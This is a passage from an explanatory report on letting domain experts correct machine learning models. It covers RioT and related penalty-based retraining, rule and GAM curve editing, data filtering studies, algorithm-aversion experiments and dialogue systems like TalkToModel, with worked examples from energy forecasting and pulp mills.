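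The prototype developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt addresses this by showing dispatchers which factors the model used for a forecast. They can report any factor they consider irrelevant to the current forecast through the interface. The final report lists three ways to use such feedback to change the model. RioT penalizes the model for using what the expert has marked as wrong, HINT rewards it for using what the expert has marked as right, and a performance rating scores the forecast itself.

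#### A small example

The idea behind RioT is several years older. In 2017, Andrew Ross and colleagues proposed Right for the Right Reasons, a method in which a person marks inputs that should not matter and training penalizes the model for depending on them. In 2019, Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting described explanatory interactive learning, a loop in which the software picks an example and shows the model's prediction and explanation, a person corrects either or both, and training continues with the correction.

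A model with two inputs illustrates this. The first input is 1 when there is little wind, and the second is 1 during school holidays. On every day in the training data, both inputs equal 1 and the price is 10 euros above average. The model predicts this difference by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Any two weights that sum to 10 fit the data perfectly, so the data do not determine which input matters.

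The training method determines how the credit is split instead. Many methods tend to produce the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the *minimum-norm* solution. Weights of 5 and 5 give a sum of 50, whereas 10 and 0 give 100, so the model splits the credit equally. When term starts and the wind stays low, the second input falls to 0 and the model predicts a price 5 above average. If low wind was the real cause, the actual price is still 10 above average.

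Now a dispatcher marks the holidays as a wrong reason. Training then minimizes

(w₁ + w₂ − 10)² + λ × w₂²

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is zero when the prediction is right, and the second is zero when the model ignores the holidays. With any positive λ, only weights of 10 and 0 make both terms zero. The model now predicts 10 after the holidays end, which is correct.

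If the dispatcher marks the wind by mistake, the same mathematics produces weights of 0 and 10:

| Correction | Weight on low wind | Weight on holidays | Prediction in training | Prediction when holidays end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Expert marks holidays | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert marks low wind | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The mistaken correction doubles the error, from 5 to 10. All three models fit the training data perfectly, so engineers cannot find the mistake by checking accuracy on that data. They need data from at least one windless day in term time. Before accepting a correction, they should therefore look for cases in which the two inputs differ, and keep some of these out of training as a test.

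Teso and Kersting's own method reaches the same result by adding examples instead of a penalty. It takes a real case, changes the input that the expert has marked as irrelevant, and keeps the answer the same. Here, it would add an invented day with low wind, no holidays and a price 10 above average, which again forces the weights to 10 and 0. If the expert is wrong about which input is irrelevant, the invented day will be false.

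#### The RioT loss function

*Right on Time* (RioT), by Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), extended this approach to time series. EXPLAIN helped fund the work, and Kersting co-wrote the paper. Deep forecasting models do not have one weight per input, so RioT uses integrated gradients to measure what the model relies on. This method moves the input step by step from a neutral baseline to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way, which gives every point in the series an importance score. A forecast covers many future time steps, so RioT averages the scores over all of them to give the expert a single explanation.

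The expert then marks the points that should not matter. The software stores this as a mask, a series of the same length with a 1 at every marked point and a 0 everywhere else. Training minimizes

total loss = answer loss + λ × reason loss

The answer loss is the usual prediction error. The reason loss is

(1/D) × Σ (e(x) × a(x))²

where D is the number of series in the training data, e(x) is the explanation for series x, a(x) is the expert's mask, and Σ means adding up over all the series. Multiplying by the mask removes every unmarked point from the sum. The model can therefore reduce this loss only by relying less on the points that the expert marked. If λ is too small, the correction has little effect, and if it is too large, training may sacrifice accuracy to satisfy the expert.

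Some shortcuts have no particular place in time. A steady hum in a sensor signal, for example, is present at every moment, and marking every moment would leave the model with nothing to use. RioT therefore also works with frequencies. It applies a Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of waves, to the explanation. The expert marks the frequencies that should not matter, and a second reason loss penalizes the marked parts of the transformed explanation. Each frequency has two components, called real and imaginary, and the loss adds the squares of both. Engineers can use the two kinds of feedback together:

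total loss = answer loss + λ₁ × time loss + λ₂ × frequency loss

#### What the tests found

In most of the experiments, Kraus and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data of a public dataset and left it out of the test data. They generated the mask from the known position of the shortcut, so no person gave feedback. The exception was a new dataset from a high-speed metal press, where the shortcut occurred naturally. The press runs at different speeds, which change the forces that the sensors record but do not affect the quality of the parts. An expert marked the regions of the curve that vary with speed. These are some of the results on test data:

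| Task and type of feedback | No shortcut in training | Shortcut, no correction | Shortcut, corrected with RioT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fault detection, time (accuracy) | 99% | 74% | 93% |
| Sleep data, time (accuracy) | 62% | 10% | 54% |
| Metal press, time (accuracy) | 95% | 66% | 82% |
| Energy forecast, time (squared error, lower is better) | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Energy forecast, frequency (squared error, lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

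RioT recovered much of the lost performance but usually not all of it. In the last row it beat the model trained on clean data, possibly because the planted signal added variety to the training. The press result is the closest to a real plant but the least certain, because accuracy without correction varied by about 14 percentage points between five training runs, almost as much as the improvement.

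The press test also shows why correction has to be repeated. The expert first marked two regions, and accuracy rose from 66 to 78 percent. New explanations showed that the model now relied on other regions affected by speed, and marking these as well raised accuracy to 82 percent. One correction was also not enough on the sleep data, where the researchers planted one shortcut in time and another in frequency. Correcting only the frequency shortcut left accuracy at 4 percent, lower than the 10 percent without any correction, while correcting both raised it to 48 percent. A dispatcher who objects to one bad reason may therefore see little improvement, or even a worse forecast, because the model has switched to another.

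Performance on the training data often falls when a correction improves performance on the test data. On the sleep data, correcting the shortcut in time reduced training accuracy from 100 to 60 percent while test accuracy rose from 10 to 54 percent. An engineer who judged the model only by its fit to the training data would reject a good correction.

Two further tests measured how much feedback RioT needs and how accurate it must be. Marking just 5 percent of the training series gave much better results than no feedback, and performance declined only slightly when up to 10 percent of the feedback was wrong. But the researchers created the wrong feedback by marking random points or frequencies, and human experts rarely err at random. A dispatcher with a mistaken theory about holidays will mark the holidays every time. Kraus and colleagues also point out that one mask can serve for many series,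 since shortcuts tend to recur. Reusing a mask saves the expert's time but copies any mistake to all of those series. For repeated errors like these, the example with two weights is a better guide than the 10 percent result.

#### Daily use at LEAG

The price forecaster is closer to routine use than the anomaly dashboard. The partners deployed the prototype, with its explanation and feedback components, on Google's cloud platform, and according to the EXPLAIN project's final report, it has delivered forecasts every day since. Several LEAG departments received access to try it in their normal work. In interviews about the Darmstadt prototypes, the researchers focused particularly on how to make them efficient for people with little time to use them.

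The final report does not state how often dispatchers objected to a reason, or whether prices became easier to predict after they did, so the daily forecasts do not show that corrections work. The published RioT tests do not show this for LEAG either, because Kraus and colleagues left series with several variables for future work, and LEAG's forecaster combines prices with weather, demand and holidays. Marking "the holidays" means marking a whole variable, which is a different task from marking a stretch of one curve. LEAG could test whether corrections help fairly easily by running the corrected and uncorrected models side by side for a few months and comparing both with the auction results.

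### Why a correction can take days

A Siamese network can usually use a correction straight away, because marking a case only adds it to the list of references that new alarms are compared with. A RioT correction changes the loss function, so it takes effect only after the model has been retrained, which takes hours or days.

Part of this time is computation. Training passes through the historical data many times, and RioT has to calculate explanations as well as predictions. To adjust the weights, it must also work out how each explanation would change if the weights changed, which takes a second round of derivatives. Kraus and colleagues found this extra computation manageable. But engineers also have to choose λ, usually by training the model with several values and comparing the results. If one run takes three hours, trying four values on the same machine takes twelve. If the new explanations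 then reveal another shortcut, as they did with the press, the engineers have to repeat the process.

After retraining, engineers have to test the new model on data it has not seen, experts should review its explanations, and someone has to install it without interrupting the service. Some explanation methods also need preparation and training before they work with a new model. A plant may prefer to collect corrections for a week and retrain once.

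### What the software has to record

A correction that takes effect days later, on another shift, is easy to lose track of. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) describes software designed for EXPLAIN that connects the steps from an operator's correction to a changed model. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating models in regular use.

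Their design starts with versioning. The software stores each prediction with the data that produced it, and tracks the explanations and explanation method used with each model. When an expert adds a label, the software attaches it to that data. Before training, it saves a fixed version of the data. For each new model, it records which data version it used, how it divided the data for training and testing, the software versions and the test results. An engineer who sees a strange forecast in March should be able to trace it to the model released in February, and from there to the labels used to train it. If a label was wrong, the plant can go back to the earlier model or retrain without it.

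The EXPLAIN project's final report adds that the system must log experts' input and distinguish artificial data from real plant data. This matters for corrections of Teso and Kersting's type, because an invented day with low wind and no holidays should not later be mistaken for a real one. However, the requirements that Faubel and colleagues published do not include recording who made a correction or how experienced that person was. Without that record, a plant cannot follow the guidebook's advice to give more weight to experienced people's feedback. Keeping it would raise legal questions in Germany, where the partners had to consider data protection and works council rules, among other laws.

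The software also checks for drift, which makes a model less accurate over time. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the plant switches to a new supplier of raw material or a sensor starts to read high. In concept drift, the relationship the model learned changes, as when deposits build up in a heat exchanger or a pump wears out. The software compares incoming data with the training data and sends an alert if they differ too much. Drift can also make operators' corrections out of date. A pattern they rightly marked as harmless may be a warning sign once the pump is worn, so a drift alert would be a good occasion to review old marks. Faubel and colleagues note that user feedback is especially important for noticing when anomaly detection gets worse, because there is often no other label to check it against. Hiding alarms from operators also reduces the feedback available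 for this purpose.

In 2023 much of this was still a plan. The feedback component was a prototype that did not yet accept feedback on explanations. By the end of the project, the University of Hildesheim had built a demonstrator that stored versioned data and models and automatically checked both for consistency.

The design also allows a plant to introduce a new model gradually. In a shadow release, the new model runs alongside the old one and nobody acts on its output. In a canary release, it handles a small share of the work first. Both let experts see how their corrections have changed the model before they have to rely on it.

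But the software can retrain a model automatically when its performance falls below a threshold, and deploy the new version. In the project's life cycle, experts review a model's explanations during initial development. Once the model is in use, the listed steps go directly from further training to updating the model. A plant would need to add expert review to every later update if it wants its experts to control lasting changes or has a legal duty to check them.

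## Experts who edit the model themselves

Dispatchers at LEAG depend on engineers to build their corrections into the model. Other researchers have built tools that let experts change the model themselves by editing a rule, redrawing a curve or filtering the training data. Most of the evidence on these tools comes from finance, medicine and the laboratory, not from industrial plants, so their value in a control room still has to be inferred.

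| What the expert edits | What changes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| An if-then rule describing the model | A layer around the model, which itself stays the same | At once |
| The curve linking one input to the prediction | The model, without retraining | When the expert saves the edited model |
| The training data | The model, through retraining | After retraining |

### Editing a rule

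*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) addresses policies that change faster than the data. Its example is a lender that approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and then lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on past decisions may keep rejecting 28-year-olds. Normally the lender would have to relabel old cases or wait for new ones, and then retrain the model.

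The method starts with a separate program that describes the model's predictions as if-then rules. The description is approximate because the model also uses many inputs that the rules leave out. The expert can change a threshold, reverse a comparison, add or delete a condition, or change the outcome. The software stores the old rule, the new rule and a *transformation*, an instruction for altering a case so that the model's prediction matches the new rule.

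Suppose a credit officer has changed 30 to 26, and someone aged 28 with a master's degree and an income of 60,000 applies:

1. The model receives the real application and predicts rejection.
2. The software finds that the applicant meets the new rule but not the old one, so the outcome should be approval.
3. Because the prediction differs from this, the software changes the age to 31, just above the old limit, and leaves everything else alone.
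4. The model evaluates the altered application. If it now predicts approval, the software returns approval, along with the edited rule and the change it made to the age.

For an applicant of 24, who meets neither version of the rule, the model's own prediction stands.

The third step tests whether the model would have approved the same person at 31. A simple filter would skip this test and approve everyone who met the new rule. If the applicant has heavy debts, the model may predict rejection even at 31. That rejection stands under what Daly and colleagues call a soft constraint. Under a hard constraint, the software approves the applicant anyway, which suits a legal requirement but discards what the model has learned from the other inputs.

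Changing only one input is riskier in a plant, where inputs depend on each other. If the software raised the digester temperature by three degrees but did not change the H-factor, it would describe a cook that cannot happen, and the model's output could be meaningless.

No experts took part in the tests, which used four public datasets on tic-tac-toe, banknotes, breast cancer and bank marketing. The corrections came from a second set of rules trained on each full dataset, including the cases held back for testing, so this simulated expert was better informed than a real one would be. Its corrections improved accuracy between retrainings when applied as soft constraints, which usually worked better than hard ones. Tic-tac-toe was an exception because fixed rules determine who has won.

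The results changed when the researchers trained the model on only 2 percent of the data and never retrained it. Hard constraints quickly overtook active learning, in which the model learns from an expert's labels for the cases it is least sure of. Soft constraints soon fell behind active learning because they rely on the model being roughly right about everything except the edited rule, and this model was not. Daly and colleagues suggest that engineers could use a widening performance gap between the two kinds of constraint to decide when to retrain.

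### Redrawing a curve

A rule of this kind only approximates what the model does. With a *generalized additive model* (GAM), the expert can see and edit the calculation itself, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

prediction = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each x is an input, and each f is a curve that gives that input's contribution to the prediction. A GAM for Kappa might start at 30, add 1.5 for wet chips and subtract 0.8 for a high alkali charge, which gives 30.7. The curves can bend, unlike the straight lines of linear regression. An expert can edit one curve without changing the others. When the outcome is yes or no, the sum is the logarithm of the odds, which can be converted into a probability.

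*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays these curves for editing. The expert selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it, draw a straight line across it or delete its effect. The expert can also make the selected part only rise or only fall, with as little change to it as possible.

The team, which included physicians, used it on a model trained on data from 14,199 patients to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for people with asthma. Researchers suspect that these patients had received care earlier, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could deny them the care that may have protected them, so the team deleted the asthma effect from the model. If a Kappa model had learned the misleading link between a raised H-factor and high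 Kappa, a process engineer would see the H-factor curve slope the wrong way.

Past data cannot show whether such an edit is right, because the patients in the test data received the same early care. A correct edit may therefore lower the accuracy score, so Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as secondary and argue for measuring how well an edited model does its intended job.

Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of an edit on a small group. The model gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger, so the team raised the older group's risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but among the 28 affected patients in the sample, the edited model newly classified two survivors as high-risk. GAM Changer shows accuracy for the whole dataset, the selected range and subgroups. It also compares the affected cases with the whole dataset,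 which revealed that a disproportionate number were women. This comparison can help editors notice groups they did not have in mind, but only if the data include the characteristics that distinguish those groups.

Some editing decisions depend on which mistakes the expert considers worse. A physician edited a second model, trained on data from 26,564 children, which predicts whether a child should be treated for sepsis. The model showed a sharp rise in risk at very high blood pressure. Such readings are most likely measurement errors, but the physician left the rise in place because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. The team planned to adapt this model for a large hospital and study its performance there, but the paper has no results from that use, so it does not show that the edits improved care.

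An expert who redraws one curve may also have to adjust others to compensate, which retraining with a penalty does automatically. Take the price model that attributes 5 euros each to low wind and school holidays, when low wind accounts for all 10. If the expert deletes the holiday effect, low wind stays at 5. On low-wind days, the forecast was already 5 euros too low in term time, and now it is 5 euros too low in the holidays as well. Penalized retraining would have moved the missing 5 euros to low wind, but here the expert has to notice the gap and raise the low-wind curve.

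The tool's other safeguards include an undo button and a history that stores every edit as a version with a time and a note. Experts can restore any earlier version and must confirm all edits before saving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards don't guarantee protection against overfitting, harmful bias or deliberate manipulation. In both medical examples, the accuracy shown on screen was calculated on 5,000 of the training cases, so a plant would need to test the saved model on data used in neither training nor editing.

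### Filtering the training data

Experts can also change a model by changing the records it learns from, which requires no knowledge of rules or curves. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested this with a model that predicts diabetes. The data cover 768 women and have known faults, such as implausible zeros in many measurements. With manual control, a health worker can drop an input or set upper and lower limits for it. With automated control, the software lists problems such as outliers, and the health worker chooses which ones it should correct. The software then retrains the model and updates the explanations.

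The researchers gave 70 people 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy. All came from one health faculty in Slovenia, and 63 of them were under 30. One group saw explanations of the training data, another saw explanations of the model, such as feature importance, and a third saw both. About 89 percent of the group that saw both raised the accuracy, and their final scores were significantly higher than those of the other two groups, although they found the task more demanding. The researchers also interviewed 30 other participants, 16 of whom indicated that explanations of the model alone were not enough to act on.

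In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) tested whether the amount of control matters. They randomly assigned 74 health workers to manual or automated control, 37 to each, and gave them 10 minutes. With manual control, 84 percent improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67 percent with automated control. Manual control took more clicks and did not produce more trust, which did not rise significantly in either group. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024), an overview of all three studies, adds that people with more experience in their field were more confident and effective with manual control.

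Higher accuracy in these sessions does not prove that the model improved. In the 2024 experiment, participants saw the model's accuracy on the test data and could keep trying, then submit their best attempt. Working this way partly fits the model to the test data. If a test set has 150 patients, a gain of one percentage point means only one or two more patients classified correctly, which could easily be luck. A plant could avoid fitting the model to the test by holding back a second set of data and revealing the score on it only after the expert has finished.

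A filter can also remove cases that will come up later when the model is in use. One example in *EXMOS* is a health worker who excludes patients over 80. A mill engineer might exclude start-ups as abnormal. Accuracy in steady production might rise, but the model would have no examples of start-up, when operators have the least support. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that the software warn users when a change removes a large share of the data, and let them return to any earlier version. A warning based only on how much data is removed might not appear when start-ups are excluded, since they may be a small part of the record.

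### When two experts disagree

Daly and colleagues define two rules as conflicting when at least one case meets both and the rules assign it different outcomes. Suppose one operator's rule is to raise the temperature when the chips are wet, and another's is to lower it when forecast Kappa is below 28. Wet chips with a forecast of 27 meet both. The researchers excluded such conflicts from their tests. Their algorithm goes through the stored rules and stops at the first one whose outcome it can obtain from the model, so the order of the list could determine whose rule applies without either operator knowing. The researchers suggest an analysis that would show experts which other rules an edit affects.

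Two edits can conflict even when they change different curves. Suppose a GAM forecasts Kappa one unit too low for a certain kind of wood. One operator raises the moisture curve by one unit to fix this, and another raises the alkali curve by one. Either edit alone would correct the forecast for that wood, but together they make it one unit too high. Software that checks only whether two people changed the same curve would not detect the conflict. GAM Changer could not yet merge separate series of edits, though Wang and colleagues planned to add this.

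Experts can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. One curve showed that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five participants found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway. One wanted the relationship to run in a single direction, and the other said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third left the trend in place, and a fourth would have asked finance experts first. More data would not settle this, because the participants disagreed partly about how the lender should treat people.

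In the *EXMOS* interviews, most participants who had seen only explanations of the model worried that a wrong change to the data would lead to bad predictions. One participant proposed letting anyone suggest a change, which a responsible group of nurses and doctors would try out and then accept or decline. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommended this but did not test it. Waiting for a panel removes the main attraction of a rule that takes effect immediately. A plant could compromise by letting an operator's edit apply for one shift while the panel considers it, except where formal approval has to come first, as in drug manufacturing.

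### Willingness to use a model, and accuracy

People may also be more willing to use a model that they can change. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) examines people's reluctance to rely on a forecasting model once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Participants predicted students' percentile ranks on a math test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most had to choose in advance whether to use it or their own forecasts.

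In the first experiment, which had 288 participants, 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the limit. Without adjustment, 47 percent chose the model. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it, and these three shares do not differ significantly.

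The participants in these experiments overrode single forecasts but did not change the model, so the experiments support model editing only indirectly. The review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) is more directly relevant. It reports that letting people choose a forecasting model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterward. It also finds that people are often good at avoiding the worst models, even if they do not pick the best. This is mildly encouraging for the pulp mill's plan to let operators choose between models.

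Greater willingness to use a model does not always mean better decisions. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants made one round of forecasts and then chose a method for a second round:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model only | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

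The last two figures do not differ significantly, so limited adjustment did little harm but did not improve the model either. Being able to adjust forecasts helped mainly because it led people to use the model instead of their own forecasts, which were worse. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. The participants had no such information, unlike an operator who has just seen a load of wet chips arrive.

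Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not. Showing participants the model's GAM curves made little difference, as 63.9 percent chose the model after seeing the curves and 60.2 percent without them. Participants saw the curves only once, before the task, so the result is weak evidence about experts who work with them every day.

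In that experiment, people who could not adjust the model were off by an average of 128 bicycles, compared with 110 for those who could adjust it within limits and 100 for those who could adjust it freely. The model's own average error was about 80. Being able to adjust the model improved people's results, but only 68 of the 280 people beat it.

Sele and Chugunova (2024) found in *Putting a human in the loop* that letting people adjust recommendations could even reduce accuracy. Their 292 participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. The option to adjust made participants choose the algorithm more often, by 7 percentage points, but it made their final decisions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations. The result probably differs from those of the earlier experiments because both sources were equally accurate,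 so choosing the algorithm more often could not make up for the bad adjustments.

The finding that 2 percentiles work about as well as 10 also suggests that a vendor could make plant operators more willing to use the system by letting them move the Kappa forecast by half a unit. But if half a unit is all they can change, they do not have final decision authority when the forecast is wrong by four.

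## Explanation as a conversation: experiments with dialogue systems

An expert who can edit a model still has to find out what is wrong with it, and a chart helps only with the question its designer had in mind. The pulp mill operators wanted to discuss a forecast as they would with a colleague. Several research groups have built systems that allow something like this, based on the idea that two parties build an explanation together by asking questions, checking their understanding and correcting misunderstandings.

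The idea comes from research on human conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how speakers establish *common ground*, the knowledge they know they share. The listener has to give evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant reply or a paraphrase. If that evidence is missing or wrong, the speaker tries again, until both believe they understand each other well enough for what they are doing. A field operator who repeats an instruction over the radio before opening a valve is following the same procedure. The effort depends on the medium, since a nod takes almost no effort but an operator at a keyboard has to type.

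Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, describes what people want from an explanation. They usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect a few relevant causes, not a complete list. An operator who asks why Kappa is heading for 34 may mean "why not 30, as on the last shift?" or "why not 32, as the forecast showed an hour ago?" These questions have different answers, and the software needs further conversation to determine which one the operator means. Katharina Rohlfing, Philipp Cimiano and colleagues, in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021), treat the person receiving the explanation as its co-author. The explainer checks how well that person is following and adjusts the help, while the person's questions and objections change what the explainer covers.

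Computer programs could answer questions about their reasoning long before today's language models. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended treatments for bacterial infections using several hundred if-then rules. Physicians could ask why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it was using. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, let an expert trace a wrong conclusion back through the rules and correct them. But William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, pointed out in 1983 that an accurate answer could still explain very little. For example, one rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but did not mention that the drug stains growing teeth, so a physician who saw only the rule could not judge when an exception was justified.

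An expert may want to follow up on an answer in several ways. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes follow-ups that add to an explanation, replace it with a different one, or validate it by other means. For example, if a counterfactual explanation suggests that a rejected applicant ask for a smaller loan, the applicant could validate it by looking at what happened to similar people who asked for smaller loans. In the study, 54 people played loan applicants, and the 29 who could follow up were generally more satisfied than the 25 who could not. However, the study tested only follow-ups that added text to an explanation, and it measured satisfaction and engagement, so it does not show whether people would catch a bad explanation.

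### An alarm that both sides get partly wrong

An invented example shows what a useful conversation might look like in a plant. A heat exchanger warms a liquid with steam. When deposits build up inside, heat passes through less easily, and the steam valve has to open wider to keep the liquid at the right temperature. At 11:00 a monitoring system raises an alarm because the valve is 62 percent open, 6 percentage points more than its model predicts, and lists deposits as the likely cause.

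The operator then suspects another cause, that the liquid is arriving colder than usual, and asks whether the model accounts for this. The software reruns the model with the usual inlet temperature and reports a predicted valve opening of 52 percent, compared with 56 percent at today's temperature. The operator learns that the model already accounts for the cold liquid, so the cold does not explain the remaining 6 points.

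The operator then reports that maintenance on the boiler has lowered the steam pressure, so the valve must open wider to let the same amount of steam through. The model has no input for steam pressure, so the software did not have this information. It prompts the operator for the time the pressure fell, and the operator enters 10:00. The software checks the record and finds that the valve was already 2 points too wide at 9:30. Lower pressure therefore probably explains about 4 of the 6 points. The operator learns that the problem began before the maintenance, keeps the process running and asks for an inspection of the heat exchanger.

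The operator will remember this tomorrow, but the software has only a note attached to one alarm. The next boiler maintenance will set off the same alarm unless engineers add steam pressure to the model.

### How TalkToModel answers a question

The software in this example answered the operator's first question by running the model again. TalkToModel works in much the same way. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, designed it for models that classify cases in a table, such as patients. Suppose a user asks what a diabetes model would predict for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10:

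1. A language model translates the question into a small formal language. Here it needs three operations, which select the patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI and request predictions. The software blocks any output that would break the grammar of this language.
2. The software runs the operations on the patient data and the diabetes model.
3. It inserts the results into prewritten sentences. In the published example, the share of these patients whom the model classifies as diabetic rises from 53.2 to 69.9 percent.

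If the user then asks how important BMI is "for this group", another operation retrieves the last selection, so the conversation stays on patients over 30.

The language model translates the question but does not write the answer, so it cannot invent a reason for a prediction, though it can still mistranslate the question. Slack and colleagues tested it on questions that online workers had reworded. The best version produced exactly the right operations for 64 to 77 percent of them, depending on the dataset. For questions that needed a combination of operations not found in its training data, the figure was 24 to 51 percent. That version used T5, a small language model by current standards, and newer models would probably do much better.

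A mistranslated question can still run and return a correct answer to a different question. The prewritten sentences offer some protection because they repeat the selection, for example "On data with age greater than 30". Like the paraphrase in Clark and Brennan's account, this repetition lets a user who had asked about patients under 30 notice the mistake and rephrase.

#### Choosing between explanations

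Questions about which inputs mattered most are harder, because different methods can give different answers. TalkToModel calculates five candidate explanations and chooses the one that appears most faithful, meaning that it best reflects what the model actually does. It tests each candidate by adding small random changes to the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. If these inputs really matter, the prediction should change a lot. The score for the top k inputs is

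F(k) = (1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x + random changes to the top k inputs)|

where f is the model, x is the case and N is the number of random trials, here 10,000. The software calculates this score for the top input, then the top two, and so on up to half of all inputs, and adds the scores together. Suppose one explanation ranks glucose first and another ranks age first. If changing glucose shifts the predicted probability by 0.20 on average and changing age shifts it by only 0.05, the first explanation gets the higher score at that step.

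The best of five explanations may still be poor. The random changes can also produce combinations of inputs that never occur, the problem Kotriwala and colleagues warned about with process signals.

#### What the user study measured

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a widely used point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in machine learning. Each participant answered five questions about the diabetes model with one system and five similar questions with the other. The last column multiplies the two before it:

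| Participants | System | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine learning professionals | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine learning professionals | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

Participants were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 seconds with the dashboard.

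These differences are large, but participants only answered factual questions about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. They did not diagnose anyone or decide whether to accept a prediction. Almost half of the errors with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer, so much of TalkToModel's advantage was that it made information easier to find.

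About 73 percent of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Only 54 percent of the machine learning professionals said the same, even though they made no errors on the questions they answered with it. One of them would "almost always rather look at the data myself". Pulp mill operators, who check a forecast by plotting the sensor data, might well feel the same. Slack and colleagues suggest showing skeptical experts the raw data alongside the answer.

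### Adding knowledge that the model lacks

TalkToModel can report that glucose is important to the model's predictions, but not why glucose matters in diabetes. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN. Researchers have tried to fill it with prepared arguments, a general-purpose language model and technical documents.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues used prepared arguments. Their software explains a prediction by showing which inputs were most important, then offers background on why such inputs matter. The researchers collected 52 arguments about credit and 60 about diabetes, partly from texts that language models had written, and edited them by hand.

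Eighty people in the UK each had two conversations, one about a credit decision and one about diabetes risk, with background knowledge available in only one. Some participants dealt with a properly trained model, and others with a model trained on reversed labels, which made it systematically wrong. In the credit conversations, participants who asked for background knowledge agreed more with the wrong model, rating their agreement at 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who did not ask. The researchers had expected background knowledge to help people notice that the model was wrong.

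This was the only difference in agreement or plausibility that remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it is fragile. It comes from comparing 13 conversations in which people asked for background with 27 in which they did not, and people who already liked the system may have asked for more. The researchers also corrected for only three comparisons at a time, although they made twelve, and the difference would not remain significant after a correction for all twelve.

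Such an effect is plausible. Savings reassure lenders, but that argument does not describe a model that has learned to count savings against an applicant. In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks how the length of a loan affects the chance of approval and gets an answer about the purpose of the loan.

When background was available, people requested counterfactuals in 36 percent of conversations, compared with 71 percent when it was not. This difference does not depend on who chose to ask for background. Because counterfactuals test how the model behaves and background arguments do not, an expert who reads about the process instead of testing the model may end up knowing less about the model.

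#### A breadmaking model that experts can correct

In *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with a model that experts can change. They worked with researchers who study French breadmaking, using 287 records of 27 measurements, such as how sticky the dough was. The second model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect the measurements. Probabilities describe how each measurement depends on those that point to it. Arrows can't run backward in time, so a measurement from the oven can't influence one from kneading.

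An expert can add or delete an arrow, and the software can then test the new diagram against the data. If the diagram implies that the color and thickness of bread are unrelated once its crispiness is known, the expert would have to reconsider, because the data in the published example strongly contradict this. The software can also estimate what would happen if a baker deliberately changed one measurement, such as the stickiness of the dough. Such an estimate is closer to what operators need than a counterfactual about a forecasting model, as long as the arrows are right.

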